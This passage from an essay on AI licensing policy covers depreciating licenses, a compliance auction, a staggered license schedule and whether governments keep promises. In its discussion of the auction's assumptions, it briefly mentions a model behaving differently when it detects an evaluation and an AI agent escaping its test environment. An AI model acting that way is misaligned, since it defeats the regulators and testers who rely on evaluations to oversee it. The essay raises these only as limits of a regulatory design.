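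Milgrom and colleagues also describe a version closer to ordinary auctions. The government auctions each license every three years, but a holder that loses receives 70 percent of the final price, and one that wins pays only 30 percent. If the price reached $200 million, a losing incumbent would receive $140 million. This 70 percent credit is fair to a company that bought its license but generous to one that received it free, so a grandfathered incumbent should have to compete without it the first time.

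### Paying developers to exceed the standard

Depreciating licenses reward whoever can earn the most from a license, which may have little to do with safety. *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers compete on how well they comply with a standard. Each developer submits a model, and the regulator rejects any that falls below a minimum. It approves the rest, pairs them at random, and gives the developer of the more compliant model in each pair an extra reward, such as a tax credit or faster release. The paper calls this an all-pay auction because developers spend money on compliance whether or not they win the reward.

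With only a minimum standard, a developer does best to spend just enough to pass. The reward gives it a reason to spend more. Suppose passing costs $50 million, and the developer values releasing its model at $60 million and the reward at another $20 million. If other developers' total values for release and reward are spread evenly between zero and $100 million, the paper's formula implies that this developer will spend about $55.5 million.

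Bornstein and colleagues report that their design raises spending on compliance by as much as 20 percent and participation by as much as 15 percent, compared with a minimum standard alone. They calculated these gains from a model and no company took part, so the results show how hypothetical developers would behave under the model's assumptions.

The design has two main assumptions. The first is that developers and the regulator test models on data from the same source, so a model will do as well in the official tests as in the developer's. This assumption could fail if a developer tunes its model to familiar tests or a model behaves differently when it detects an evaluation. The second is that more compliance always costs more. Bornstein and colleagues support this with small image classifiers trained to identify gender. As the share of training images from underrepresented groups rose from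 5 to 50 percent, a measure of unequal error rates fell from about 22.6 to 9.4. This is good evidence about one kind of fairness, but much weaker evidence about the cost of stopping an AI agent from escaping its test environment.

Random pairing can also be unfair, since the draw might pair the two safest models. The paper suggests repeating the draw many times or distributing rewards by rank. A tax credit may be worth little to a newcomer with no profits to tax, so a cash payment would be fairer.

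This auction allocates approval and rewards rather than choosing five companies from six. Every model that meets the safety minimum can be released, so the auction fits an uncapped system better. A capped authority could borrow the idea of scoring applicants on safety beyond the minimum, but the paper's results would not automatically apply to a contest for a fixed number of licenses.

### Six years with five licenses

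The earlier example had five licenses, four incumbents (A, B, C and D) and two newcomers (E and F). In a mixed design, the incumbents could receive provisional licenses that end after three, four, five and six years, in an order drawn by lot. Officials would reserve the fifth license for a newcomer and award it at the end of year 2, which leaves time to write the standard. All six companies would have to pass the same safety test by then. Licenses won in a contest would last five years, and no company could hold more than one.

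| End of year | License that opens | Who may apply | A possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The reserved license | E, F and other newcomers | E wins |
| 3 | A's | A, F and any other qualified company without a license | A keeps it |
| 4 | B's | B, F and any other qualified company without a license | F replaces B |
| 5 | C's | C, B and any other qualified company without a license | C keeps it |
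| 6 | D's | D, B and any other qualified company without a license | B replaces D |

In this version, A, B, C, E and F hold the licenses at the start of year 7, and D does not. B lost one contest and, two years later, won another. E's license opens at the end of year 7 and A's opens a year later, so contests continue annually.

F has five chances to win a license in six years. If no other newcomer applies and every contest is even, it has about a 97 percent chance of winning one by the end of year 6. If incumbents beat it nine times in ten, its chance is still about 67 percent, mostly because it has an even chance of winning the reserved license.

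Incumbents might accept this. In the earlier calculation, a permanent license was worth 100 to an incumbent that discounted future money at 10 percent a year, and blocking the law might be worth 40. Before the draw, a provisional license with an even chance of one five-year renewal is worth about 47. But an incumbent that draws the three-year license gets only about 39, so the government should pass the law before holding the draw.

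Suppose B fails the safety test at the end of year 2. Officials stop its frontier training at once but let it keep serving customers with models they consider safe. B has six months to fix the problem and retake the test. If it passes, it can resume training, but its license still ends after year 4. If it fails, it loses the license, and F can take over in the middle of year 3 because it has already passed. F should receive a full five-year term, since the 18 months left on B's license would be too short to justify building much. If no qualified company wanted the license, officials should leave it unused rather than lower the standard.

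If C voluntarily stops training for eight months in year 4 to investigate a dangerous result, it keeps its license. C doesn't need a rule like the one that makes airlines use their slots, because it has to compete for its license again after year 5 anyway. The license's end date should not move, or a holder could delay a contest by pausing. Officials should instead count a well-documented pause in C's favor when they score the next contest. If C lost eight months of the license's value by pausing, its chance of renewal would have to rise by about 20 percentage points to make up for the loss. Officials may not be able to promise that much, so some cautious developers would still lose by pausing.

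### Would a government keep its promise?

The design depends on a government being willing to let A's license end in year 3, and the precedents are discouraging. Iceland made its temporary fishing quotas permanent, the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely in 1995 when they could have let it expire, and Congress stopped letting challengers compete for broadcast licenses at renewal. In each case, incumbents had years to lobby, and few challengers were strong enough to lobby against them.

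Doubt that a promised contest will happen can be enough to prevent it. Suppose F must spend $1 billion to prepare for the contest, has an even chance of winning, and would gain $5 billion from a license. If F is sure that the contest will happen, its expected gain before costs is $2.5 billion, so it prepares. If F thinks there is only a 30 percent chance of a contest, the expected gain falls to $750 million, which is less than the cost of preparing, so it stays out. F needs to believe that the contest is at least 40 percent likely to justify preparing. If F stays out, officials find no credible challenger in year 3 and extend A's license, which seems to confirm that F was right to doubt them.

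Staggered end dates help because only one incumbent at a time faces the loss of its license. If all four licenses expired together, the companies would lobby together, and the government might have to choose between extending every license and halting most of the country's frontier training. When only A's license is ending, its competitors may want A to lose it, but they may instead support an extension in the hope of getting one themselves later.

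The law should also give a provisional license an expiry date that only new legislation can extend. To revoke a license, officials must build a case and defend it in court, but they don't have to do anything for a license to expire. If officials don't hold a contest on time, the law could require a draw among the applicants that have already passed the safety test, including the holder. The holder would then have no reason to delay the contest unless it expected to lose on merit, and even then delay would gain it only an equal chance in the draw, not more time.

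Incumbents can still strengthen their position by signing long contracts, as the Seabed Authority's contractors did by investing. Each license could require that any contract for computing power extending past the license's end date allow the developer to cancel or transfer the commitment.

These measures make the promise credible enough to be useful against a company whose staff and data centers are within the government's reach. A legislature can still repeal them, and would be tempted to if A's models were essential to hospitals or the armed forces by year 3. The authority could reduce that temptation by requiring every license holder to keep a tested plan for continuing essential services after it loses the right to train.
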